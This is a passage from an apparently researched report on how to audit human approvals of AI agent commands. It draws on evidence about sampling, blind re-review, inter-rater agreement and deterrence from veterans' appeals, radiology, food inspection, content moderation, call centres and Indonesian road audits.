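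The same sample is far too small to evaluate individual judges. If 100 judges shared the work equally, reviewers would see about 20 new-rule cases from each judge in a year. A judge who errs in 8 percent of cases has a 21 percent chance of making three or more errors in those 20, while a judge who errs twice as often has a 15 percent chance of making one or none. To estimate each judge's accuracy to within five percentage points every month, reviewers would have to read about 42 of the 60 cases each judge decides, or 4,200 a month in all. GAO recommended that the Board study how consistently its judges decide, and the Board objected on grounds of judicial independence. Even if the Board had been willing, it would have needed a larger sample or several years of pooled results to compare individual judges.

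An organisation that wants a figure for each unit has to sample each unit separately. US unemployment insurance is audited this way because the states run it and the federal government wants to know how accurately each one pays. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B*, auditors examine at least 360 paid claims a year in each of the ten states with the smallest workloads, and at least 480 in each of the others. At an error rate of 10 percent, 360 cases give a margin of error of about three percentage points. Precision depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the share of claims audited, so small states have a much larger share audited than big ones. If a company instead audits 5 percent of each person's approvals, its estimates will be least precise for the people who approve the fewest.

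### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every approval has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, auditors first sort approvals into groups, such as commands that delete data and commands that don't, and then draw a set number at random from each. In a risk-weighted sample, they draw a larger share of the approvals from groups where mistakes are more likely or more harmful.

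To compare them, suppose the approver makes 400 approvals a week, 40 for risky commands and 360 for routine ones, and two in each group are wrongful. The error rate is then 5 percent for risky commands and about 0.6 percent for routine ones. The table shows what 20 audits a week would produce over 13 weeks if the auditor recognizes every wrongful approval in the sample. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated overall error rate and the true rate of 1 percent.

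| Weekly sample | Wrongful approvals found per quarter | Average error rate in the raw sample | Standard error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random, 20 from all 400 | 2.6 | 1.0% | 0.6 points |
| Stratified, 2 risky and 18 routine | 2.6 | 1.0% | 0.6 points |
| Risk-weighted, 10 risky and 10 routine | 7.2 | 2.8% | 0.6 points |
| Risk-weighted, 18 risky and 2 routine | 11.8 | 4.6% | 1.3 points |
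| Risky only, 20 | 13.0 | 5.0% | No estimate possible |

Risk-weighted samples find more wrongful approvals, but they make the approver look worse than they are. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each finding by that approval's chance of being sampled. With ten audits in each group, a risky approval has a 1 in 4 chance and a routine one a 1 in 36 chance, so a wrongful risky approval counts as 4 and a wrongful routine one as 36. The auditor finds an average of 0.5 wrongful risky approvals and 0.056 wrongful routine ones per week. After weighting, the total is 2 + 2 = 4 wrongful approvals in 400, which is the true rate. The auditor must record each approval's chance of selection when the sample is drawn, and the method fails if any group has no chance of selection.

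Splitting the audits evenly between risky and routine commands nearly triples the number of wrongful approvals found, without making the estimate less precise. Shifting even more audits to risky commands makes it much less precise. With only two routine audits a week, each wrongful routine approval found counts as 180, so the estimate jumps whenever the auditor happens to find one. Dividing the audits in proportion to the size of each group barely improves precision here, but it guarantees that every week's sample includes some risky commands.

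Tax audits show the same trade-off with real data. The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits suspicious-looking returns to collect money. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one sample could do both. Using the known results of random audits from 2006 to 2014, they simulated different ways of choosing 600 of those audits a year. Random selection recovered $12.7 million. Picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but the estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4 percent.

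Their compromise was to sort returns into bins by predicted risk, draw more heavily from the riskier bins, and weight the results. It recovered $41.5 million, and its estimates were off by only 0.4 percent on average. But individual estimates varied about twice as much as those from random selection. The researchers could reduce that variation by guaranteeing every bin a minimum chance of selection, at some cost in revenue. In an audit of approvals, such a minimum would also keep approvers from treating any kind of request as safe from audit.

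A random sample of approvals over-represents the busiest approvers, so it gives the right error rate for approvals but not for the average approver. The U.S. Department of Labor's *PIIA 2024 Methodology and Program Description* warns of a similar problem in its sample of weekly payments. People who claim for longer are more likely to be sampled, which distorts any unweighted description of claimants.

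If approvers get worse as a session goes on, as Anthropic's testers seemed to, 20 consecutive approvals from one session will tend to be good or bad together. An auditor would find out much more from 20 approvals from different sessions, but would have to learn the background of 20 different tasks. The auditor could stratify the sample by position in the session to make sure it includes late approvals.

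### Draws that nobody can predict

All these calculations hold only if approvers behave the same way whether or not an approval will be sampled. If they can tell in advance which ones will be, the audit measures their best behaviour. Air pollution monitoring in the United States gives unusually clear evidence of this. To save money, many stations measure particles only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare the air around these stations on monitored and unmonitored days.

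Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7 percent where a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero where the air had recently been good. The gap disappeared when a station closed, and stations that measured every day had no gap. Local governments were also 10 percent more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on a monitored day. Weather has no six-day cycle that would explain this, so people were probably timing their pollution, or their efforts to reduce it, around the monitoring schedule.

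The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found that the air was dirtier when monitors were off. The gap averaged about 9 percent at certain stations that run one day in three, and was about 4 percent at stations meant to run daily, which have no schedule to exploit. The inspectors noted that local agencies could switch a monitor off when they expect a bad day, though they did not find malice at any specific station. They recommended restricting access to the schedule, and the EPA agreed. Letting a manager exempt a busy week or a difficult project from an audit of approvals would be like letting an agency switch off its monitor.

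A randomised trial in Chile compared predictable and unpredictable inspections. Officials visited markets to stop vendors from selling hake during a fishing ban, following a consistent schedule in some places and an unpredictable one in others. Researchers sent "mystery shoppers" to see who was still selling hake. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports that predictable visits were less effective because vendors learned how to get around them. Some hid the fish, and others froze it and claimed it had been caught before the ban, according to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*.

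Checking every twentieth approval is a bad way to reach an audit rate of 5 percent, because an approver who learns which one was checked can count ahead to the next. Quotas can also leave gaps. The Board of Veterans' Appeals selects cases on a rolling basis until it has enough for the month, so if the quota fills early, the last cases of the month are not reviewed. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had earlier found that the Board did not make sure its sample covered decisions from the end of the fiscal year, although fixing this would not have changed the 2001 accuracy rate much. The Board had fixed the problem by the time of GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005).

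Two simple methods avoid such gaps. A program can give each approval an independent 5 percent chance of audit just after the approver decides, but the auditor's workload will then vary, usually between about 11 and 29 cases a week in the example. Or it can wait until the week is over and draw exactly 20 approvals at random from the complete log. The second method is easier to staff, but it leaves less time to undo a wrongful approval.

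### Sampling rejections as well

US unemployment insurance samples both paid and denied claims to catch wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. A sample of paid claims alone, however large, would miss everyone the state had wrongly turned away. *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from the National Employment Law Project, explains that the Department of Labor reviews a separate random sample of each state's denied claims, and that states have to take part.

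Rejections are usually so few that an auditor can re-examine a large share of them in little time. In the earlier table of 1,000 items, the approver rejected 18 and approved 982. If each case takes the same time, re-examining all 18 rejections takes less than half as long as re-examining 5 percent of the approvals. The auditor would find that ten of the rejections were wrongful and eight were correct.

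To estimate the approver's catch rate on real cases, the auditor needs both the eight correct rejections and the number of bad items the approver let through. A 5 percent sample measures the second number poorly, because each wrongful approval among the 49 audited stands for about 20 in the full set. The true catch rate is 40 percent, but the auditor has a 54 percent chance of finding no wrongful approvals, in which case the approver seems to have caught every bad item. If the auditor finds one, the estimated rate is 8 out of 28, or 29 percent, and if two, 17 percent. After twenty such batches, with nearly 1,000 approvals and 360 rejections re-examined, about two estimates in three would fall between 34 and 48 percent, provided the auditor judges every case correctly.

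## Judging a sampled approval a second time

An auditor can misjudge a case just as an approver can. How often this happens depends partly on whether the auditor sees the approver's answer first, whether they judge the case afresh or look only for clear errors, whether they work alone or with a second auditor, and who settles disputes. Radiologists, food inspectors and content moderators have worked under very different arrangements.

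### Seeing the first answer

Many American radiologists review each other's work through RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology. When a patient returns for a new scan, the radiologist reviews the earlier images and scores the earlier report. A score of 1 means agreement. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 mean that the earlier radiologist got a diagnosis wrong, with higher scores for more obvious diagnoses. A 4 means that radiologists should almost always make the correct diagnosis.

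Reviewers who work this way rarely object. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes a Canadian practice where ten radiologists scored 1,705 earlier reports and disagreed with 12 of them, or 0.7 percent. Other studies that used RADPEER scores found disagreement rates between 2.9 and 4.4 percent.

Radiologists disagree far more often in a blind re-review, where the second reader has not seen the first report. Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, slipped 119 scans back into the normal workload of a Montreal hospital, where another specialist read each one as if it were new. In 15.1 percent of cases, the two reports contradicted each other on a clinically relevant finding or one of them left it out. In another 9.2 percent, they placed the finding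 differently or disagreed about its severity. The researchers had expected about 5 percent. They cite a meta-analysis in which second readers who had seen the first report found major discrepancies in 2.0 percent of CT scans, and blind readers in 12.1 percent. The blind figure is uncertain (confidence interval 4.4 to 29.4 percent).

Guérin and colleagues think blinding is the main reason for the gap. A reader who already has a plausible report may stop searching too soon. Reviewers may also be reluctant to criticise colleagues. O’Keeffe and colleagues mention a study in which some reviewers gave a report the top score but criticised it in the comments. The American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports that outside reviewers found significant errors in 3 to 4 percent of examinations, up to ten times the rate from internal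 RADPEER reviews. The foundation runs such outside reviews, so it has an interest in that comparison.

Part of the gap has causes other than blinding. RADPEER reviewers report what they regard as errors, whereas Guérin and colleagues counted any difference between two reports, and most of those differences hardly affected treatment. RADPEER reviewers can also skip cases when they are busy, and O'Keeffe and colleagues suspect that they skip the complex ones. Even in O'Keeffe and colleagues' own practice, where software picked the cases at random, reviewers left 24 percent of them undone.

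A much larger study from breast screening suggests that seeing the first reader's decision affects the second reader less when that decision was a pass. In England, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, and at some centres the second can see what the first decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed data on 1.1 million women. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader wanted further tests, the second reader agreed in 74.7 percent of cases if they could see that decision and in 69.8 percent if they could not. When the first reader had passed the woman, the second reader asked for tests in 2.3 percent of cases, whether or not they could see that decision.

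Auditors of approvals are in a similar position to those second readers, because somebody has already passed every case they see. They may not become more lenient if they really repeat the examination, but a RADPEER reviewer, whose main job at that moment is to read the new scan, may not repeat it. The English comparison is observational, though. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women at centres where the second reader was blind. Blinding the second reader cannot explain that, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

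It is hard to keep an audit of approvals blind, because an auditor who sees only approvals knows the original decision in every case. Mixing in rejections helps, because the auditor then has to consider that any given case might be one. With the 49 approvals and 18 rejections from the earlier example, though, an auditor who always guessed "approved" would still be right 73 percent of the time. The auditor should also see the log only up to the moment of approval, because anyone who knows that Grigorev's command deleted a database will find it obvious that he should have refused.

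A blinded auditor can't consider the approver's reasons, which may include information missing from the log. To address this, the auditor can record a blind verdict, then read the approver's answer and reasons, and record any change of mind separately.

### Fresh judgments and clear errors

An auditor can judge afresh whether they would have approved something, or look only for clear errors, meaning approvals that no careful approver could have given. Judging afresh turns up many more disagreements, but most may not matter much. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* covers three studies of CT scans of injured patients, in which second readers disagreed with 26 to 37 percent of first readings. In one of the three, the second reading changed the care of only 2.3 percent of patients. For abdominal scans, the discrepancy rate was 17 percent, and the discrepancies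 changed treatment for 3 percent of patients.

If a company held every such disagreement against its approvers, it would mostly be blaming them for differences of opinion. Looking only for clear errors is fairer to them and takes less time. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau reviews experiments on scientific peer review and finds it more dependable for filtering out weak submissions than for ranking strong ones. If auditing is similar, auditors will be more reliable on clear errors than on borderline cases.

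But a clear-error standard hides the borderline cases, which are often the ones that reveal a badly written rule. The measured error rate also depends on what auditors count as clear, as it does at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A graded scale like RADPEER's records both clear errors and borderline cases, so a company could count only the clear errors against an approver and use the rest to improve its rules. The grades for borderline cases would depend as much on the auditor as on the approver, however. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a finding that radiologists in the same institution gave a score of 2 in anywhere from 0 to 7.3 percent of their reviews.

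### Cohen's kappa

An organisation can find out how much a verdict depends on who gives it by having two auditors judge the same items separately. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree, but this is misleading when they reject few items. For example, if two auditors each reject 5 percent of 1,000 items and agree on 92 percent, each rejects 50 items, but they both reject only 10 of the same ones.

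| | B passes | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| A rejects | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Although 92 percent sounds high, B rejected only 10 of the 50 items that A rejected. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if each auditor rejected the same number of items at random, then

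κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means the auditors always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Here, both would pass an item by chance 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the time and both would reject it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time, so pₑ is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If the auditors had each rejected half the items and still agreed on 92 percent, kappa would have been 0.84.

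Kappa tends to fall as bad items become rarer, so a low kappa does not prove that the auditors are careless. Suppose each auditor rejects 80 percent of bad items and 4 percent of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the items are bad, kappa is 0.59. If 2 percent are bad, kappa is 0.22, even though the auditors are just as skilled. In that case, of every 1,000 items, each auditor correctly rejects 16 bad ones and wrongly rejects 39 good ones, and the two auditors wrongly reject mostly different items. Comparing kappas between two departments is therefore unfair if bad items are rarer in one of them.

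Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With the 260 approvals that the auditor in the last section examined each quarter, and the rates in the table, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about −0.05 to 0.37. And kappa depends on what counts as agreement. Guérin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86, "almost perfect" on the usual scale, for whether a scan showed any relevant finding, but only 75.6 percent of the paired reports fully matched. Two auditors may likewise agree that an approval was wrongful but disagree about why, so they should record their reasons as well as their verdicts.

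### One auditor or two

A second auditor catches some of what the first one misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms in which first readers found 616 cancers. Second readers, who did not know the first readers' results, found another 82 but also recalled 612 more women for tests.

Reviewing each sampled approval a second time takes considerable extra labour. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* cites an estimate that a single review of 5 percent of just five types of radiological examination would take a skilled radiologist over 60 hours a year. An organisation that mainly wants to find wrongful approvals would do better to give the second auditor different cases. Suppose each auditor notices half of the wrongful approvals, independently of the other. Two auditors who examine the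 same 20 cases will notice three quarters of the wrongful approvals among them. If they examine 20 different cases each, they will notice only half, but the sample will be twice as large, so they will find a third more in total.

Second auditors are more useful for confirming objections. With the error rates used above for kappa and 2 percent of items bad, one auditor rejects about 55 of 1,000 items, of which only 16 are bad. If a second auditor examines those 55 blind, both will reject about 14, of which 13 are bad. The share of justified objections rises from 29 to 89 percent, but the second auditor passes three bad items that the first had caught. This works less well if the auditors make the same mistakes, for instance because they attended the same misleading training.

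### Food inspectors in King County

The most direct evidence that a second judgment can change later decisions comes from restaurant inspections in and around Seattle. In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) reports a trial in which he and the health department randomly assigned half of the food safety inspectors to review each other's work. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. Elias (2017), the manager who ran the programme with Ho, says in the presentation *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* that the pairs visited restaurants outside both inspectors' usual areas and took turns leading. The two inspectors scored violations separately, then compared results. In weekly meetings, the whole group discussed the parts of the health code that caused the most disagreement.

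The inspectors disagreed in 60 percent of the joint visits. The figure is high partly because a single difference anywhere on the form counts as a disagreement. If a form had 50 items and two inspectors agreed on each one 98 percent of the time, they would still disagree somewhere in 64 percent of visits. But the differences affected major items, and Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, note that inspectors cited these differently even when they agreed on the risks to food.

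Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17 to 19 percent. The increase came from inspectors who had previously cited few violations, so the group also became more consistent. Since no colleague was present on these visits, the result looks more like learning than correction or deterrence. An inspector told Ho that watching a colleague had exposed weaknesses in their own work, and that inspectors who always go out alone fall into fixed habits.

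The trial cannot show which part of the programme worked, because the reviewing inspectors also received guidance and training based on their disagreements. The rise in citations also does not prove greater accuracy, because nobody knew how many violations there really were. But it seems unlikely that the inspectors who had cited least were right all along and that their colleagues persuaded them to change.

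The county made peer review permanent. By Elias's figures, it took an extra 44 hours per inspector per year, which raised the time spent on training and quality assurance from 7 to 9 percent of working hours. But large differences between inspectors remained. After the county began rating restaurants publicly, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, though independent observers saw no appreciable change in the kitchens. Ho and Elias suspect that the ratings made inspectors reluctant to record violations.

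### When the auditor's answer is the right answer

Facebook's contracted moderators, who decided whether posts could stay up, worked under a much harsher system. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes a site in Phoenix run by the contractor Cognizant. Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions, and a quality assurance worker judged them again. Facebook employees then checked some of those verdicts. A moderator who removed a post correctly but gave the wrong reason lost points, and one whose accuracy fell below 95 percent risked losing the job. The site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. A site in Tampa regularly missed a target of 98 percent, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay.

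Weekly samples of this size are too small for a threshold as strict as 95 percent. If 55 decisions were audited each week and all counted equally, a moderator who agreed with the auditor 97 percent of the time in the long run would still fall below 95 percent in nearly one week in four. Moderators could appeal, which they called "getting the point back", and they had good reason to do so every time they lost one.

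"Accuracy" here meant agreement with the auditor. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct. A moderator could therefore score well by predicting the auditor's answer, whether or not it followed the rule. Moderators could also score well by following a local rule that auditors shared. Three former moderators told Newton that, on a point Facebook's standards did not cover, a team leader had decided to permit images of choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin.

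Newton's account relies on a dozen current and former employees of one site, and he does not measure how often moderators guessed the auditor's view instead of applying the policy. Workers he interviewed in front of their boss were more positive. But other moderators told the Washington Post that constant accuracy measurement was as stressful as a quota (*Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle*, carried by HeraldNet).

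### Carelessness or an unclear rule

Facebook caused some of the moderators' errors. Its rules treated mockery of a "premature" death differently from mockery of other deaths but didn't define "premature". When Senator John McCain died of a brain tumour at 81, moderators debated whether his death was premature. According to BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*, a few months later Facebook added a definition that limited the term to external causes such as accidents and murders. An auditor who had marked the McCain decisions as wrong would not have learned how carefully the moderators had read the posts. Six employees also told Newton that they had made mistakes because outdated guidance appeared at the top of their feed.

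Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) acknowledges that judgments can vary when policies are not prescriptive enough. A team in Austin checked moderation decisions for inconsistencies that might mean a policy needed changing.

An auditor can often tell carelessness from an unclear rule by checking whether the approver agrees on the facts. Ho describes two Seattle inspectors who both saw a restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs but disagreed about whether to cite it. If one had missed the eggs, attention or skill would have been the more likely explanation. Approvers and auditors could write down what they think a command will do before saying whether the rules allow it. If both write that it deletes a branch from the shared server and only one thinks this is forbidden, the company should look at its rule. If the approver instead wrote that it deletes a local copy, the rule isn't the problem.

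The pattern of disagreements can also help show their cause. If twenty approvers all disagree with the auditor over the same kind of request, the rule is probably unclear, or the auditor has misread it. If one approver disagrees with the auditor over many kinds of request that colleagues handle without trouble, the problem probably lies with that approver. Timing can help as well. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) found that food inspectors' strictness varied with the time of day and with what they had found at their previous inspection. Disagreements that cluster late in a shift suggest fatigue, because an unclear rule would be just as unclear earlier in the day.

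When the cause is still in doubt, the company can show the case to several other approvers without telling them the earlier answers. If their answers differ, it would be unfair to blame the original approver. If they all reject the request, the original approver probably made a mistake, though they may have lacked information the others had.

King County's inspectors turned their disagreements into more precise rules. One exercise in Elias's presentation covers food that restaurants may keep outside the safe temperature range for up to four hours, with a table listing the five conditions for this and how much discretion the inspector has on each. If a restaurant keeps chicken at 120 degrees Fahrenheit with no written procedures, no known starting temperature and no discard time, the inspector must cite a violation. If cooked meats carry discard times but the manager can't find the written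 procedures for the first time, the inspector may let it pass and check at the next visit. Two inspectors can still reach different verdicts on the second case without either being wrong.

### Settling disputes

In Cooper and colleagues' original trial, 13 English breast screening centres sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 settled them by group discussion. A third reader is quick and has no earlier verdict to defend, but is still one person who can be wrong. In O'Keeffe and colleagues' practice, a committee examined ten clinically significant discrepancies and upheld them all. But they also cite a study in which several specialists re-judged 25 such discrepancies from elsewhere and agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.11 to 0.20), probably in part because disputed cases are harder than average. O'Keeffe and colleagues conclude that a single adjudicator is probably not enough.

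Discussion can reveal why two people disagreed, which a third person's vote cannot, but it favors whoever has more power or is more aggressive. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* warns of bias when unblinded reviewers work under the person they are reviewing. In Phoenix, moderators were not supposed to lobby the quality assurance workers. Some still waited at one auditor's car and threatened to beat him up unless he changed his ruling, and the auditor started bringing a gun to work.

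Staff in King County had feared that peer review would cause tension, but most of the comments that Ho and Elias quote are enthusiastic. The trial there was meant to build consistency, not to rank inspectors. Guérin and colleagues quote a warning that peer review can be used to coach people or to judge them, but not to do both well. A company that needs both could have the approver and the auditor discuss what the rule should say, and have someone who has not heard that discussion decide whether the approval was wrongful.

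## Setting the audit rate and the consequences

An approver who skips a check saves time at once. They face a consequence only if the item was bad, the auditor selects it and notices the problem, and the employer acts on the finding. Multiplied together, these chances are small, so an ordinary audit is a weak threat. In field experiments, some people behave much as this calculation predicts, while others stay honest even when they would gain by cheating.

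### The approver's calculation

Let b be the base rate, c the catch rate of an approver who checks, a the audit rate, d the share of sampled wrongful approvals that the auditor recognises, F the penalty for each one recognised, and k the effort a check takes. F and k are easiest to compare if both are measured in minutes of the approver's time. A penalty of 60 is then one that the approver would give up an hour to avoid, such as a retraining course or an awkward talk with a manager.

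An approver who says yes without looking lets through every bad item, and can expect to lose b × a × d × F per item. One who checks spends k and still misses a share 1 − c of the bad items, so the expected loss is k + b × (1 − c) × a × d × F. Checking is the cheaper choice when

b × c × a × d × F > k

Suppose 1 percent of items are bad, a careful approver catches 80 percent of them, the auditor re-examines 5 percent of approvals and recognises half of the wrongful ones, and a check takes the approver two minutes. Then 1,000 checks take 2,000 minutes and avert an average of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.2 penalties. To make checking worthwhile for the approver, a penalty must be as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, or more than four working weeks, and few employers could impose that for a single wrongful approval.

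| What the auditor or tester does | Penalties averted by 1,000 checks | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examines 5% of approvals | 0.2 | 10,000 minutes |
| Re-examines every approval | 4 | 500 minutes |
| Plants bad cases in 2% of items and scores them all | 16 | 125 minutes |
| Re-examines 5% of approvals and penalises skipped checks, whether or not the item was bad | 25 | 80 minutes |

Even if the auditor re-examines everything, which takes twenty times as much work as a 5 percent sample, the penalty must still be equivalent to a working day, because bad items are rare and the auditor misses half of them. Planted cases work better because the tester decides how often they occur and already knows the right answer.

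The last row assumes that the auditor recognises half of the skipped checks and never accuses anyone who did check. The base rate then doesn't affect the calculation, because an approver who skips a check risks a penalty on good items too. To recognise skipped checks, the auditor needs a log of what the approver looked at, such as whether they opened a script before agreeing to run it. An approver who learns what the log records can open the script without reading it, so this kind of audit probably also needs some planted cases.

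Making checks quicker also lowers the penalty needed. If a better prompt cuts a check from two minutes to one, the penalty needed falls by half, as it would if the company doubled the audit rate. An employer can also count time spent on checks towards productivity targets, so that approvers lose less by doing them.

At these rates, a developer who would lose more than 250 minutes of their own work to a bad command has reason to check it even without an audit. For the employer, if the average wrongful approval does less than 250 minutes' worth of damage, two-minute checks take more time than they save, and an audit that enforces them adds to the loss. This is a reason to reserve heavy auditing for deletions, payments and other actions that can do serious harm.

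A penalty large enough to make approvers check requests may also make them refuse requests unread. With a penalty of 10,000 minutes, an approver loses an expected 2.5 minutes by approving an item unread and the same by checking it (two minutes for the check and half a minute for the bad items it misses). If the agent tries another route after a refusal, refusing may lose the approver only a few seconds. Rejecting everything then loses the approver the least time, unless the auditor also samples rejections.

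The formula depends only on the product of its factors, so it gives the same result for a 5 percent audit rate with a penalty of 10,000 minutes as for a 50 percent rate with a penalty of 1,000 minutes. The lower rate requires less auditing but is harder on careful people. At 400 requests a week, an approver who checks everything would still let through about 40 bad items a year. The auditor would find one of them, and the approver would lose four weeks' pay for an honest miss. An approver who never checks would be caught about five times a year.

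The formula also leaves out pride, habit and reputation. Someone who would rather spend two minutes reading a request than approve it unread will check even without audits. Few people redo the calculation for each prompt, so an approver used to reading requests may keep reading them when it is no longer worth the time, and one used to clicking yes may not react when the audit rate doubles. An audit finding can also hurt an approver's reputation with colleagues, even if the employer does nothing. A fundraising company happened to run a good test of how much these things matter.

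### False pledges at a call centre

The company telephoned people from 16 call centres to collect donations for non-profit organisations. Callers earned a bonus for pledges above a target and received it before the money arrived, so they could earn more by reporting pledges that nobody had made. Head office rang back a sample of donors within hours. At the end of each week it deducted the bad pledges from callers' pay and told callers and their supervisors about them. Each call-back cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to know how few call-backs would be enough.

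*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyses the experiment that followed. From June 1994, the company rang back 25 percent of pledges at each of four centres, so it could measure cheating equally well at all of them. It passed on only some of the results, so that callers saw as many bad pledges as they would have at a rate of 0, 2, 5 or 10 percent. Partway through, it changed this visible rate at three of the centres. Neither callers nor supervisors knew about the experiment.

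The researchers counted a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected or the person denied having pledged. They separately counted donors who had changed their minds. At the four centres, there were about 1.9 suspicious pledges for every 100 that donors confirmed. Compared with a visible rate of 25 percent, the figure was 3.1 higher when callers saw no checking, but only 0.6 to 0.8 higher at visible rates of 2, 5 and 10 percent. With all 16 centres included, the increase was still largest when callers saw no checking, but it did not fall steadily as the visible rate rose. At 5 percent it was 1.9, larger than at 2 percent.

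This suggests that a modest audit rate can have much of the effect of a high one, provided that approvers can see it. The callers worked out the rate from their own pay. Nagin and colleagues estimate that at a call-back rate of 10 percent, a caller who made up four pledges a week would have a 25 percent chance of seeing no deductions in a week. If three such callers compared notes, the chance that none of them had seen a deduction would be only 1.6 percent, so they would soon notice if checking stopped.

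An auditor who re-examined only 5 percent of approvals would be much harder to notice. If the approver above never checks, each of the 52 bad items that reach them in a quarter has a 2.5 percent chance of leading to a finding. The chance of no finding all quarter is 0.975^52, or 27 percent. An approver who hears only about mistakes could reasonably conclude that nobody is looking. Telling approvers each week how many of their decisions an auditor re-examined, including the sound ones, would take almost no effort.

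Most callers didn't cheat more when checking seemed to stop. At the centre with a visible rate of zero, 16 of the 39 employees surveyed had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. Among all the callers surveyed, each suspicious pledge that went unreported in the first week was associated with 1.27 more in the second, perhaps partly because the same people cheated every week. This link was weaker among employees who thought the company treated them well (0.89) than among the others (1.60).

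The approver's calculation can't explain why the typical caller invented almost no pledges. A deduction took back only what the false pledge would have earned. Callers risked dismissal if they had an unusually large number of suspicious pledges, but they could gain from an occasional invented pledge and had little to lose at any call-back rate below 100 percent. The calculation also predicts that people who would struggle to find another job should be the most cautious, but those callers reacted more strongly to an unreported pledge than the others did (1.31 against 0.73). Nagin and colleagues speculate that poor impulse control might both harm someone's job prospects and make quick gains harder to resist. If so, a penalty months later will do little to deter such a person, whereas a planted case can have a consequence within seconds.

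The company didn't randomly vary how well it treated employees, so the experiment cannot show that better treatment would reduce cheating. The company also had high staff turnover and paid close to what many callers could earn elsewhere, and more loyal employees might have cheated less. Inventing a pledge also requires a deliberate lie, unlike clicking yes at the end of a long session.

### Village roads in Java

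A much larger change in the audit rate had a surprisingly moderate effect in Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a road with government money. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project, more than its usual annual budget. Government auditors normally examined about 4 percent of such projects. Olken randomly chose areas where villages learned, after the award but before building began, that their projects would certainly be audited. 283 villages received this warning and 325 did not.

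To measure theft, Olken sent a separate team of engineers and surveyors. They dug core samples to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel each road contained, asked local suppliers about prices, and asked villagers what wages they had received. Olken also built test roads to estimate how much material is lost in honest construction. After allowing for that loss, he compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. On average, 24 percent of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by eight percentage points.

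The result is good evidence of deterrence, but not of correction or learning, because officials spent the money before anyone judged their accounts, and the engineers' measurements did not depend on what the auditors found.

The audit rate rose 25-fold, but the missing share fell by only about three tenths, to just under 20 percent. The other factors in the calculation must therefore have been small. The auditors' findings mostly concerned faulty procedures and seldom amounted to proof of theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Officials mainly had to fear embarrassment, since auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting and officials caught stealing often had to return the money in public. A company that re-examines every approval but can't show from its logs what the approver saw would have a similar problem.

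The audits also led officials to give more project jobs to their relatives. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that they replaced one form of corruption with another that auditors were less likely to challenge. Similarly, if an audit of AI actions covers only requests that a person approved, a developer can easily escape it by writing more rules that let commands run without approval. The auditor should therefore also sample actions that ran under these rules, and treat the decision to write a rule as an approval.

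Olken also tested whether villagers could replace the auditors. Sending hundreds of invitations in a village raised attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money by about 40 percent, and in some villages people could also submit anonymous comments. Neither measure reduced missing spending by much on average. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal interest in checking, but had no effect on missing materials. Comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which kept village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters. Asking colleagues to check each other's approvals is likely to fail in the same way unless they would have to deal with the consequences of a bad approval themselves.

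### Hospital supplies in Buenos Aires

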